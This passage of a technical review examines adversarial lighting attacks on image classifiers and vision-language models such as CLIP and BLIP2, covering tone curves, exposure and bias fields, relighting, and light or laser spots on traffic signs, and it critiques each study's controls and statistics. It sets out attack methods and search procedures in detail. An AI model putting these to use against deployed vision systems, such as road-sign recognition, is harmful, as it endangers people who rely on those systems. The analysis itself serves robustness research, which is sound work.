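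The distribution constraint discourages slopes close to zero, which give many different tones nearly the same lightness and create flat patches. It favors a large average absolute slope, so a slope of −1 counts as much as a slope of +1, and the constraint does not discourage reversals. The paper's printed objective has the opposite sign and would favor flat patches, but its explanation and loss function make the intention clear.

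Another weakness of the reward is that doubling every slope doubles it but leaves the curve unchanged, because the curve's formula divides by the average slope. The search can therefore increase the reward without making the picture any more natural.

### Success rates and transfer

Sun and colleagues attacked 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each class. The full attack fooled ResNet50 on 97.53% of them, DenseNet121 on 96.19%, VGG19 on 98.97% and MobileNet-v2 on 99.14%. On 1,095 photographs from Places-365, a set of labelled scenes, its success rates against three networks ranged from 96 to 99%.

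The images made against ResNet50 also fooled DenseNet121 in 28.63% of cases, MobileNet-v2 in 43.42% and VGG19 in 44.08%. Across all 12 pairings of the four networks, the share of images that also fooled the second network ranged from 19 to 45%. For faint pixel noise, that share was only 4 to 7% in the same test, so ordinary mistakes by the second network explain little of the transfer.

On average, a stronger noise attack, limited to 4/255, transferred about as well as the lightness attack. It did better in five of the 12 pairings, by up to 10 points, and worse in the other seven, by up to 14. An attack that bends an image's colour curves transferred better than the lightness attack in every pairing, with rates of 41 to 62% from ResNet50.

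### What realism costs

Sun and colleagues also ran the attack with different combinations of its features, always against ResNet50. In the table, transfer is the average over the other three networks, and a lower LPIPS means a smaller visible change from the original image.

| Slopes may be negative | Random start | Naturalness constraints | Success on ResNet50 | Average transfer | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
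| No | No | None | 84.33% | 20.0% | 0.072 |
| No | No | Range | 73.69% | 12.6% | 0.041 |
| No | No | Distribution | 83.65% | 18.5% | 0.066 |
| No | No | Both | 73.96% | 11.5% | 0.039 |
| Yes | No | None | 94.24% | 25.1% | 0.080 |
| No | Yes | None | 85.56% | 26.3% | 0.097 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 99.04% | 57.9% | 0.195 |
| Yes | Yes | Both | 97.53% | 38.7% | 0.124 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to ordinary photography. Curves that preserve the order of light and dark and obey both constraints fooled ResNet50 on 73.96% of the photographs, but their average transfer rate was only 11.5%. The headline figures of 97.53% success and 29 to 44% transfer depend on the random start and on curves that are allowed to reverse the order of light and dark.

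Almost all of the drop caused by the two constraints comes from the limit on range. Separately, negative slopes and the random start raise average transfer by 5 and 6 points, but together they raise it by 38. This is probably because the search can keep the negative slopes in the random start only if the attack permits them.

Sun and colleagues defend reversals on the grounds that real light is complicated, and that adding or removing a lamp can make a dark surface lighter than its neighbour. A lamp can do this because it lights some parts of a scene more than others, but the curve changes all pixels of the same lightness in the same way. If a face in the shade and a dark jacket in the sun both have a lightness of 0.3, a lamp in the shade brightens only the face, whereas the curve gives both the same new value. The argument therefore supports local changes of light better than it supports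 a global curve that slopes downward.

Even the order-preserving curves are unlike normal camera settings. Each of the 64 pieces covers a narrow band of tones, and a steep slope can sit right next to a shallow one, whereas a camera's tone curve bends gradually. Hsiung and colleagues' one-parameter attacks succeeded on 5.9% and 9.5% of ImageNet photographs, so success may rise steeply somewhere between one parameter and 64. However, the two experiments used different limits and photographs, and neither tested intermediate numbers of parameters. Repeating the fourth row with 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces would show how much of the 73.96% needs fine control over the tones.

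The experiments also lack a random baseline. Solarising images lowers vision-language models' accuracy even without any search, so some of the lightness attack's errors may come from curves that would confuse almost any network. Testing ResNet50 on the random starting curves alone would separate these errors from those the search adds.

### A test with real lamps

Sun and colleagues tried to reproduce their altered images with real light. They photographed each of 50 objects and computed an attacked version of the photograph, using 16 pieces instead of 64 and no random start. They then arranged the lighting by hand until the scene resembled the attacked version, and photographed it again from the same position. The new photographs fooled the classifier for 40 of the 50 objects (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67 to 89%).

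In the paper's example, ResNet50 misclassifies a cup after the relighting. The main visible change is that the shadows of the cup and some bookshelves are darker. A global curve can't darken only those shadows, because it also darkens every other surface of the same lightness. The second photograph therefore shows a different change from the one the attack computed, so its wrong label doesn't confirm that the curve works in the physical world.

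A person also judged when the two scenes looked alike. The paper does not report how closely they matched or how many lamp arrangements the researchers tried for each object. If they tried several and kept the one that fooled the classifier, the 80% would include successes from this second search with real lamps.

The test also has no control with untuned light. Photographing the same 50 objects under lamps placed without reference to the attacked images would show how many of the 40 errors the attack caused and how many came from unusual lighting in general.

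## What happens when light varies smoothly across the image?

A lamp brightens nearby surfaces more than distant ones, so unlike a tone curve, it can change two equally bright pixels by different amounts. The simplest model of this multiplies the image by a smooth field, a set of factors that change little from one pixel to the next. For example, a field that falls evenly from 1.25 at the left edge of a 224-pixel-wide image to 0.75 at the right edge changes by about 0.002 per pixel.

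A smooth field still gives an attacker much more freedom than a single brightness factor. In the earlier two-pixel example, the pixels had values of 0.8 and 0.4 and loss gradients of +1.0 and −1.5. Brightness had to rise by 12.5% to increase the loss by 0.025. If the two pixels lie on opposite sides of the image, a smooth field can brighten the first and darken the second. The loss then rises by 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.4 per unit of change, so a change of 1.8% in each direction produces the same increase. If the pixels are neighbours, the field must change both by almost the same factor, and the advantage disappears.

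### Exposure fields on retinal photographs

Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery*, studied photographs of the retina, which doctors use to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Uneven exposure is common in these photographs because light has to enter and leave through the pupil and the curved inside of the eye reflects light back onto itself.

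Their first attempt gave every pixel its own exposure factor:

$$\max_E \; J\big(f(x \odot E),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|E-1\|_p < \epsilon$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The limit controls how much the factors differ from 1, but not how much neighbouring factors differ from each other. The altered photographs looked noisy, and the researchers rejected the method as a model of camera exposure.

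They then borrowed a technique called exposure fusion. A photographer takes the same picture at several exposures, and software blends the best-exposed parts of each. The attack simulates the exposures by multiplying the original image by powers of two:

$$x_i = x \cdot 2^{e_i}, \qquad -\lambda \le e_i \le \lambda$$

If the adjustment multiplies stored pixel values, setting e = 1 doubles them, which corresponds to about 4.6 times as much light under gamma 2.2.

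The blending takes place in a Laplacian pyramid, which separates an image into levels of detail. Software blurs the image and stores the difference between the original and the blurred version as the first level, which contains the finest detail. It then shrinks the blurred version and repeats the process. The last level is the small, blurry picture that remains. Enlarging the levels and adding them together restores the image. On each level l, the attack takes a weighted average of the exposures:

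$$\hat{x}^{\,l} = \sum_i W_i^l \odot \hat{x}_i^{\,l}, \qquad \sum_i W_i^l = 1$$

The weights W differ from pixel to pixel, and the attack adjusts them with the sign of the gradient.

The formula is simpler than it looks. Blurring, shrinking and subtracting all preserve multiplication by a constant, so every level of exposure i is just the original level times $2^{e_i}$. Unless the brighter copies clip, the weighted average therefore reduces to

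$$\hat{x}^{\,l} = M^l \odot \hat{x}_{\text{original}}^{\,l}, \qquad M^l = \sum_i W_i^l\, 2^{e_i}$$

In effect, the attack sets one gain, M, for each pixel at each level. With exposures of −1, 0 and +1 and weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 2⁻¹ + 0.5 × 2⁰ + 0.3 × 2¹ = 1.2.

This also explains why fusion avoids noise. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in an even patch of the retina both have the value 0.40. A free exposure map with factors of 1.1 and 0.9 turns them into 0.44 and 0.36, which looks like grain. In the pyramid, the finest level is close to zero there, so multiplying it by 1.1 or 0.9 changes almost nothing. The coarser levels can brighten or darken the patch, but enlarging them smooths out their differences, so the two pixels change together. Fusion avoids noise despite having more adjustable numbers than the free map. Three levels of a 224 by 224 pixel image need 65,856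 gains per colour channel, compared with 50,176 for the free map.

Where the retina does have fine detail, however, the attack can change each detail separately. Signs of retinopathy include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A gain of 0.5 on the finest levels would roughly halve the contrast of such a bulge. A doctor might then grade the image differently too, in which case it would not count as an adversarial example. Cheng and colleagues scored the quality of the altered photographs automatically and did not ask doctors to grade them.

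### Strong attacks that transfer differently

The experiments used EyePACS, a large public set of retinal photographs, and three networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and EfficientNet) retrained to grade them. Cheng and colleagues also tested a second version of the attack, in which every pixel mixes the values of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood as well as the different exposures. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the three networks for white-box attacks and over the six pairings for transfer attacks.

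| Attack | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One level (equivalent to a free exposure map) | 100 | 58 |
| Fusion on three levels | 99 | 9 |
| Fusion on five levels | 92 | 8 |
| Fusion on three levels, mixing neighbouring pixels | 100 | 60 |
| Momentum noise, limited to 32/255 | 100 | 19 |

Fusion on three levels almost always fooled the network it was designed for, but its images fooled other networks only 8 to 11% of the time. Noise added in a single step, a much weaker attack, transferred at similar rates. The paper reports no error rate for random exposure weights, so the optimisation may not have caused even these few errors.

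The version that mixes neighbouring pixels transferred much better, but it does more than change the exposure, because mixing neighbours can blur or sharpen a picture. It also altered the photographs far more. On the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images, its best score was 0.7, while plain fusion never scored below 0.97. The 60% transfer rate came from the best of several settings. The rate fell to 39% with five levels, and to 35% when each pixel mixed a 5 by 5 neighbourhood.

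### Bias fields on chest X-rays

Medical scans often contain a bias field, a gradual change in brightness that comes from the imaging process and not from the patient. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, attacked X-ray classifiers with such a field. They build the smoothness into the formula by writing the logarithm of the field as a polynomial in the pixel coordinates:

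$$\ln B(u,v) = \sum_{s,t} a_{s,t}\, u^s v^t$$

The attack multiplies each pixel of the X-ray by the value of a field B at that point. A pixel brightens by 22% where the natural logarithm of B is 0.2 and darkens by 18% where it is −0.2. The attack can also warp the field's coordinates by moving a grid of control points. Penalties discourage large coefficients and strong warps, and the search takes ten steps of fixed size.

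The researchers used 5,863 chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia" and three networks that classified 88 to 89% of them correctly. The smooth fields fooled these networks in 34 to 39% of cases, while most of the iterative noise attacks reached 100%. However, the smooth fields transferred better, with 6 to 20% also fooling another network, compared with at most 2.5% for noise.

Finer control of the warp barely improved the attack, which fooled ResNet50 in 38.0% of cases with 16 control points and 38.3% with 256. Removing the polynomial's lowest powers, which describe the broadest changes, halved the success rate to 18.8%. It also cut the number of terms from 66 to 15, so the smaller search may partly explain the drop.

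Tian and colleagues attribute the better transfer to smoothness and realism. In the retinal experiments, however, the smoother version of fusion transferred worse than noise, so this explanation doesn't hold in general. The size of the changes is a more likely explanation. A single coefficient in the X-ray attack can move by up to 0.6, which multiplies the brightness by 1.8 wherever its term equals 1, whereas fusion left the retinal photographs almost unchanged. X-ray networks may also simply make similar mistakes on any unevenly lit image, and a test with random polynomial fields of the same strength would help show whether they do.

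### Twelve fixed masks

Jain, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, dispensed with the search. They wrote down 12 masks and added each of them to every test image at 23 strengths k, from −2.2 to 2.2 in steps of 0.2:

$$x' = x + k\,a(u,v)$$

The attack needs neither gradients nor access to the classifier. One of the 23 strengths is zero, so each image has 264 altered versions. The masks add to the pixel values, so they resemble haze more than lamplight.

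The paper writes Mask 1 as a sum of four terms, which simplifies for a 32 by 32 pixel image to

$$a = 30\Big(1-\frac{u}{32}\Big) + 70\Big(1-\frac{v}{32}\Big)$$

At strength 1, the mask adds 100 grey levels in the corner where u and v are zero and nothing in the opposite corner. The other two corners gain 70 and 30 levels, and the average over the image is 50. At strength 2.2, the corner where u and v are zero gains 220 levels, so every pixel there that started above 35 would exceed the maximum of 255.

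The abstract's description of the images as "subtly altered" fits strength 0.2, which adds at most 20 levels, but not the upper half of the range. At strength 1, the average change is about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest shift that Hsiung and colleagues allowed in their brightness attack. At strength 2.2, the average change is more than twice as large.

Jain and colleagues tested four families of networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and CalTech256, a set of object photographs in 257 categories. For the VGG and ResNet networks, they shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels. In the paper's graphs, accuracy falls as the strength moves away from zero in either direction, but the paper gives exact figures only for a strength of −1.4, at which masks that normally brighten the image darken it. The table gives these figures for ResNet18 and the approximate change in grey levels that each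 mask makes at that strength. The falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a network from 90% accuracy to 81%.

| Mask | Pattern | Range of change | Average change | Fall on CIFAR-10 | Fall on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ramp from one corner | −140 to 0 | −70 | 8.6% | 32.5% |
| 2 | Almost uniform | −84 to −56 | −70 | 7.2% | 31.4% |
| 3 | Diagonal ramp | −112 to −28 | −70 | 7.4% | 30.0% |
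| 4 | Diagonal ramp | −140 to 0 | −70 | 7.2% | 30.7% |
| 5 | Dark corners | −358 to 0 | −90 | 13.2% | 53.7% |
| 6 | Dark centre, bright corners | −202 to +157 | −112 | 66.7% | 89.9% |
| 7 | Dark centre, bright corners | −140 to +218 | −50 | 32.1% | 73.9% |
| 8 | Dark centre, bright corners | −70 to +288 | +20 | 9.8% | 53.3% |
| 9 | Stripes | −140 to +80 | −17 | 54.7% | 85.4% |
| 10 | Stripes at right angles to those of Mask 9 | −140 to +80 | −17 | 50.9% | 72.6% |
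| 11 | Different ramp in each quarter | −140 to −28 | −80 | 11.0% | 39.1% |
| 12 | Two quarters darker, two brighter | −140 to +140 | About 0 | 13.6% | 47.0% |

The first four masks provide a control that the paper does not discuss. Mask 2 simplifies to 50 + 10(u − v)/32, so at strength 1 it adds between 40 and 60 levels everywhere, which is close to a uniform brightness change. Masks 1, 3 and 4 are far more uneven but have the same average, and they lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for all eight combinations of network and dataset in the paper. For these ramps, the damage seems to come almost entirely from the overall darkening rather than its unevenness.

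The most harmful masks are either extreme or not smooth. Mask 6 subtracts about 200 of 255 levels along a cross through the centre, which turns much of the subject black. Mask 5 concentrates the change in the corners, much like strong vignetting, and was far less harmful on CIFAR-10. Masks 9 and 10 change the average brightness only slightly, but they cut the image into bands about five pixels wide, with jumps of up to 210 levels between neighbouring bands. Those sharp edges make the masks effective because they contain the higher frequencies to which ordinary networks are more sensitive. Jain and colleagues also note that the stripes work at low strengths. Because the stripes are not smooth, however, they are weak evidence about smoothly varying light.

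This experiment is strictly a corruption test, because every image receives the same masks. Jain and colleagues, who also trained networks on the masks as a defence, acknowledge that a fixed attack may fail where an adaptive one is needed. Their test could easily become an attack by choosing the worst of the 264 versions of each image. At 1,000 images per second, this would take about 44 minutes for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate would be at least as high as that of any single mask, and reporting the smooth masks separately would show how much an attacker gains by choosing the direction of the light.

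### Relighting with a learned renderer

Multiplying an image by a field, or adding one to it, ignores the shapes in the scene. A real lamp to the left of a cup brightens the cup's left side and throws a shadow to the right, whereas applying a field changes the cup only as part of a flat picture. Two attacks from 2025 use IC-Light, an image generator that redraws a photograph under new lighting. IC-Light is a diffusion model, so it produces an image by removing noise step by step. It has learned from examples how light usually falls on objects, but it does not calculate the path of light.

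*When Lighting Deceives* presents the Illumination Transformation Attack, or ITA. It describes the light as a sum of N soft-edged spots, each with a centre c, an intensity I and a radius r:

$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-c_i\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

A light with an intensity of 0.8 and a radius of 40 pixels contributes 0.80 at its centre, 0.49 at 40 pixels away and 0.11 at 80 pixels. The experiments used three lights, so the attack has 12 adjustable numbers. Intensities range from 0.5 to 1.0 and radii from 10 to 50 pixels. IC-Light turns each combination of these values into a relit photograph.

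The researchers treat IC-Light as a system without usable gradients, so they search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method. In each round, CMA-ES draws 20 light settings from a bell-shaped distribution, renders a picture for each and obtains the target model's label probabilities. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that worked best. ITA is a black-box attack because it uses only these probabilities from the target model, but it can require up to 4,000 queries for a single photograph over 200 rounds.

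The objective penalizes LPIPS, the learned measure of visible difference, and lights that are less than 50 pixels apart, but it sets no hard limit on how much the photograph may change. The printed objective adds these penalties to the classification loss, but the search has to raise that loss and lower the penalties, so one of the signs is probably a misprint.

The researchers tested four versions of CLIP on 300 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. The models had to match each photograph to one of 80 labels. The researchers also relit the photographs with random lights, a control missing from the tests of the other smooth-light attacks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

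| Model | Original photographs | Random lights | Optimised lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 |

Random lights alone caused between 36 and 62% of the total drop in accuracy. For example, they accounted for 26 of the 42 points lost by OpenAI's CLIP. Optimised lights lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 25 points. However, the optimised result comes from up to 4,000 attempts per photograph, while the random result apparently comes from a single draw. Testing 4,000 random settings per photograph and keeping the worst would show how much of the further drop is due to the search method rather than the number of attempts.

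The study also lacks a control for the renderer. IC-Light redraws the whole photograph and can alter details unrelated to light. The researchers mention reconstruction artefacts as a reason for the LPIPS penalty. Passing the photographs through IC-Light with even lighting would have shown how many errors come from the redrawing. Without that control, the 26 points that two of the models lost under random lights are an upper estimate for the effect of unoptimised light itself. Two attacks that change light only in parts of the scene did less damage to the same models.

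The largest model, EVA-CLIP, lost the least accuracy, and the researchers suggest that size makes models slightly more robust. The evidence for this is weak because the four models also differ in their training data. The two ViT-L/14 models are the same size, but one lost 34 points and the other lost 42.

Two lights fooled OpenCLIP more often than three. This attack can't set a light's intensity below 0.5, so it can't switch off the third light, which may brighten something that helps the model recognise the object.

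The researchers also showed the relit images to six larger models that describe pictures and answer questions about them. Optimised lights lowered the share of correct answers, as judged by GPT-4, by 20 to 26 percentage points, and random lights lowered it by 3 to 15. The question-answering models use the same kinds of image encoder that the attack had targeted, so this is a weaker test of transfer than unrelated models would be.

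Random light also caused many failures among the indoor navigation agents in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*. In a separate test of 21 fixed intensities, one agent's success rate rose and fell irregularly by almost ten points, so neither dim nor bright light alone explains the failures.

### Freeing the lighting image

*Light as Deception* describes LightD, the other attack that uses IC-Light. LightD gives the renderer a separate lighting image, a plain colour gradient. Two colours, a direction and a weight for the first colour define this image. GPT-4o proposes the starting colours and direction from the photograph. The attack then follows the gradient of the loss through IC-Light, which the designers of ITA considered impossible, so LightD is a white-box attack.

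The attack has two steps. The first adjusts the two colours and the weight, about seven numbers in total. The second adjusts every pixel of the lighting image separately, and averages the gradients over five resized copies so that the result depends less on exact pixel positions. The loss favours wrong outputs and relit images that a CLIP model scores as similar to the original.

The second step resembles the per-pixel version of the vignetting attack. Once each pixel of the lighting image can change independently, nothing in the formula keeps the light smooth. Any smoothness has to come from IC-Light, which the attack is also meant to exploit.

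The results suggest that this extra freedom accounts for most of the attack's effect. The researchers attacked BLIP2, a model that writes captions, on 1,000 COCO photographs. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. A higher score means a closer match.

| What the attack adjusts | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photographs) | 1.330 |
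| Colours and weight | 1.136 |
| Pixels of the lighting image | 0.868 |
| Both | 0.811 |

Adjusting only the colours and weight produced 37% of the full drop, and adjusting only the pixels produced 89%. The 37% figure is the better guide to how BLIP2 responds to smooth coloured light, but even that may be too high, because the paper reports no score for photographs that IC-Light relit without optimisation.

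GPT-4o contributed little to the strength of the attack. The score after both steps was 0.829 with random starting colours and 0.811 with GPT-4o's. The researchers present its proposals mainly as a way to make the light suit the scene, but they also prompt it for colours and a direction that "effectively obscure the details in the image" and suggest dark colours such as black. A person might also find such a picture harder to recognise, which would make a wrong caption weaker evidence of a flaw in the model.

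LightD also lowered the accuracy of BLIP, an earlier model from the same series, from 86.5% to 58.3% on questions about COCO photographs. The lightness attack of Sun and colleagues, which had fooled ResNet50 almost every time, lowered it only to 79.8% when the LightD researchers adapted it to this task. The attack's weaker effect may be due to the change of task as much as the change of model, since a model that misreads an object can still give the same answer to a question about the number of people in a picture. None of the LightD experiments measured classification, so they don't show how often its lighting would change a classifier's label.

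## How do light spots and overexposed areas mislead?

A light spot changes only a small area of the image, unlike a smooth brightness change. It can wash out the detail that identifies an object or add a bright shape that a classifier misidentifies as part of something else.

### Modelling a spot

A lamp adds to the light already falling on a surface. If a pixel has the linear value $s_k$ in colour channel k, the spot changes it to

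$$s'_k = \min\big(1,\; s_k\,(1 + I\,C_k\,w(d))\big), \qquad w(d) = \min\Big(1,\,\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{d-r}{a}\Big)\Big)$$

The intensity I is the lamp's light as a multiple of the existing light, and C is the lamp's colour, from 0 to 1 in each channel. The profile w stays at 1 until the distance d from the spot's centre reaches the radius r, then falls to zero over a soft edge of width a. With a radius of 20 pixels and an edge of 10, a pixel 25 pixels from the centre receives half the lamp's full light.

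This model has seven adjustable numbers: two for the centre, one each for radius, edge width and intensity, and two for colour if the strongest channel is fixed at 1. A white lamp with an intensity of 3 quadruples the light, so every channel with a linear value above 0.25 clips and the spot becomes overexposed.

Many attacks use a simpler operation called alpha blending, which mixes the encoded pixel value with a fixed colour:

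$$x'_k = (1-\alpha)\,x_k + \alpha\,C_k$$

The opacity α runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid colour). The table shows both operations applied to the red paint and white letters of a hypothetical stop sign, with colours given as encoded red, green and blue values. Both lamps have an intensity of 3.

| Operation | Red paint | White letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
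| White lamp | 1.00, 0.38, 0.38 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Blue lamp | 0.60, 0.20, 0.38 | 0.75, 0.75, 1.00 |
| White shape, α = 0.5 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 |
| Blue shape, α = 0.5 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.88 |
| Black shape, α = 0.5 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 |

The blue and black shapes halve several values, while neither lamp lowers any, so a blended shape is closer to a translucent sticker than to a lamp. *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022), a paper on attacks with reflected light, says that colours such as black are impractical to produce with light, and it uses colours such as white and yellow in its physical tests.

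Blending at α = 0.5 removes detail by halving every difference between pixels under the shape, without clipping any pixels. The white lamp instead erases the difference between letters and paint in the red channel and slightly increases it in the other two, so the letters stay readable. The letters would disappear only if the lamp raised the light to about 34 times its original level.

Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, replaced such formulas with a neural network. They attacked traffic-sign classifiers with simulated sunlight, headlights and flashlights. A simulator designed for shadows, which changes only lightness, could not reproduce the way light alters the saturation of red paint or reflects off black paint. They therefore trained a generator G to produce the change:

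$$x' = x + G(x, M)$$

The mask M is 1 inside a circle and 0 outside it. For the digital experiments, the researchers took four images of each type of sign and adjusted their lightness or colour by hand until they looked naturally lit. They then applied these adjustments at 100 random positions and sizes per image to create the training examples. The realism of the simulated light therefore depends on their visual judgement. The formula also allows the generator to darken pixels.

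### Searching without gradients

The attack by Hsiao and colleagues adjusts only the circle's centre and radius. It is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's confidence scores, so it has to estimate how the loss J responds to each parameter. It makes a small trial change h to one parameter at a time:

$$g_j \approx \frac{J(P + h\,e_j) - J(P)}{h}$$

P contains the current parameters, and $e_j$ changes only parameter j. The attack then moves the parameters a fixed distance in the direction of g. This technique is called zeroth-order optimisation because it uses only values of the loss, not its derivatives.

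Suppose the loss is 0.50 for one circle. Moving the circle one pixel right raises the loss to 0.53, and moving it one pixel down lowers the loss to 0.46. The estimated gradient is (0.03, −0.04), with length 0.05. A step of two pixels in this direction moves the circle 1.2 pixels right and 1.6 pixels up. If the loss hardly changes in any direction, the attack restarts from a random point.

With three parameters, each step takes four queries, so 120 queries allow about 30 steps. A tester with free access to the classifier could skip the search and test every circle instead. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, trying ten radii at each pixel gives 10,240 circles, which take about ten seconds to test at 1,000 images per second.

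*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* presents an attack named MSLA that places a coloured triangle on a photograph. It has nine adjustable numbers: three for the position and radius of a circle, three angles that place the triangle's corners on the circle, and three for colour. MSLA finds them with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

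1. Create 50 random triangles and obtain the model's label probabilities for each altered photograph.
2. Compare small groups of triangles and keep the most harmful in each group as parents.
3. Combine the parents' numbers, so that a red triangle in the upper left and a blue one in the lower right might produce a blue one in the upper left.
4. Change some of the numbers at random, and repeat from the scoring step with the new triangles.

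The search ends when the model gives a wrong label or after 200 generations, so it can use up to 10,000 queries per photograph. A genetic algorithm does not need the loss to vary smoothly, and its random changes help it escape settings that are only locally best.

In the robot experiments of *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, each query is a complete attempt at a task, so running thousands would be impractical. The attack uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the most informative or promising spotlight settings to try next.

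### Circles of light on traffic signs

Hsiao and colleagues tested their circles on two traffic sign datasets, the German GTSRB and the American LISA. They attacked two classifiers per dataset and sorted the images into day and night by average lightness. The table shows success rates in percent after different numbers of queries.

| Signs | Classifier | 40 queries | 120 queries | 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
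| GTSRB, day | CNN-1 | 50.4 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| GTSRB, day | CNN-2 | 49.2 | 60.9 | 71.9 |
| GTSRB, night | CNN-1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.5 |
| GTSRB, night | CNN-2 | 85.6 | 93.4 | 94.9 |
| LISA, day | CNN-1 | 76.0 | 82.2 | 86.5 |
| LISA, day | CNN-2 | 63.8 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| LISA, night | CNN-1 | 76.1 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| LISA, night | CNN-2 | 94.2 | 98.8 | 99.2 |

The attack success rate on the German signs was about 30 percentage points higher at night. The researchers found no such trend for LISA and suggest that its many night images made the classifiers more robust. Their figures support this for CNN-1, but CNN-2's failure rate at 120 queries rose from 73.0% by day to 98.8% at night.

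The high success rates after only 40 queries suggest that many different circles cause errors. The paper's search method, zeroth-order optimisation, starts slightly worse than the two others tested but overtakes them as the number of queries grows. The paper does not report how often a single random circle works, so the share of errors due to the search is unknown.

The researchers also compared shapes on 100 signs from each collection, with 120 queries per sign. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of signs out of 96 and 95, so they probably include only signs that the classifier initially labelled correctly.

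| Shape | GTSRB | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 81.3% | 63.2% |
| Ellipse | 82.3% | 50.5% |
| Triangle | 68.8% | 29.5% |
| Quadrilateral | 78.1% | 40.0% |
| Pentagon | 79.2% | 43.1% |

Every circle is also an ellipse, so the lower rate for ellipses on LISA must come from the search, which had to adjust more parameters with the same 120 queries. The low rates for triangles may have the same cause.

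In a physical test, the researchers used reflected sunlight by day and a flashlight at night to fool a classifier on all four real signs they tried. Four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 40% and 100%. Before each attack, the researchers also refined the light generator on a video of the same sign under similar light, so the result does not show how the attack would perform on an unfamiliar sign.

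### Unusually fragile classifiers

The choice of classifier may explain part of these high success rates. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, point out that researchers keep testing attacks on the same few networks, mainly LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Researchers usually train each network on only one collection of signs, which makes it hard to tell whether a weakness comes from the network's design or its training images.

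Researchers trained three standard sign classifiers and five general-purpose networks on both collections, then attacked a stop sign and a speed-limit sign with two types of printed pattern, one faint and one conspicuous. LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool and gave the wrong label with the highest confidence. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both types of pattern, but ResNet18 and EfficientNet were more vulnerable.

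The attack's success also depended on the training images. When the researchers moved a camera towards a printed stop sign with the faint pattern, the LISA-CNN design gave the attacker's chosen label 100% of the time when trained on LISA, but only 1.7% of the time when trained on GTSRB. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that this is because LISA is smaller, with 6,834 images to GTSRB's 51,839.

This evidence is limited because the study tested very few signs and used printed patterns instead of light. It is still directly relevant to Hsiao and colleagues, whose CNN-1 classifiers are LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Their CNN-2 comes from the same published code as the third standard classifier, which contains a spatial transformer, a component that learns to shift, rotate and scale an image before the rest of the network classifies it. They did not attack any general-purpose networks.

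Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) did include general-purpose networks in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*. They tested digital shadows, light patches and simulated obstructions on two traffic sign datasets and report high success rates for the attacks. Networks with a spatial transformer were the most resistant, especially to changes in light. The daytime results of Hsiao and colleagues fit this pattern, with CNN-2 failing slightly less often than CNN-1, but on LISA at night CNN-2 failed more often.

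### Laser spots

*Adversarial Laser Spot* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attacked ResNet50 by adding groups of small coloured spots to everyday photographs. Each spot adds five adjustable numbers, two for its centre and three for its colour, or only the first two if the colour is fixed. The tests used 10 to 50 spots, which software blended linearly into the photograph.

The researchers designed a genetic algorithm for their physical tests, but in the digital tests they drew spots at random until the label changed. They ran the digital tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50 had labelled correctly. Spots of random colours changed ResNet50's label for 75.8% of the photographs, red spots for 82.6%, green for 87.7% and blue for 78.7%. The average number of queries ranged from 143 to 241.

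These success rates reflect the worst of many random arrangements, not a typical one. If one arrangement in 100 changes the label of a particular photograph, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 random arrangements will change it.

The altered photographs transferred unusually well to other networks. Depending on the colour of the spots, 74 to 91% of the photographs that fooled ResNet50 also fooled ResNet101, and 81 to 88% fooled VGG19. Inception-v3 was fooled least often, by 32 to 65%. The search used only ResNet50's output, not its gradients, so the spots were not closely fitted to that network. This suggests that cluttering a photograph with bright dots confuses many networks. Some of these networks may also have mislabelled some photographs before the attack, which would inflate the transfer rates.

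In an outdoor test with real lasers on a stop sign, the attack succeeded in 29 of 36 photographs taken from the front but only 15 of 36 taken from the most oblique angle. Because the test used only one sign, it is better evidence of the attack's sensitivity to viewing angle than of how often such an attack would work elsewhere.

### Coloured triangles and CLIP

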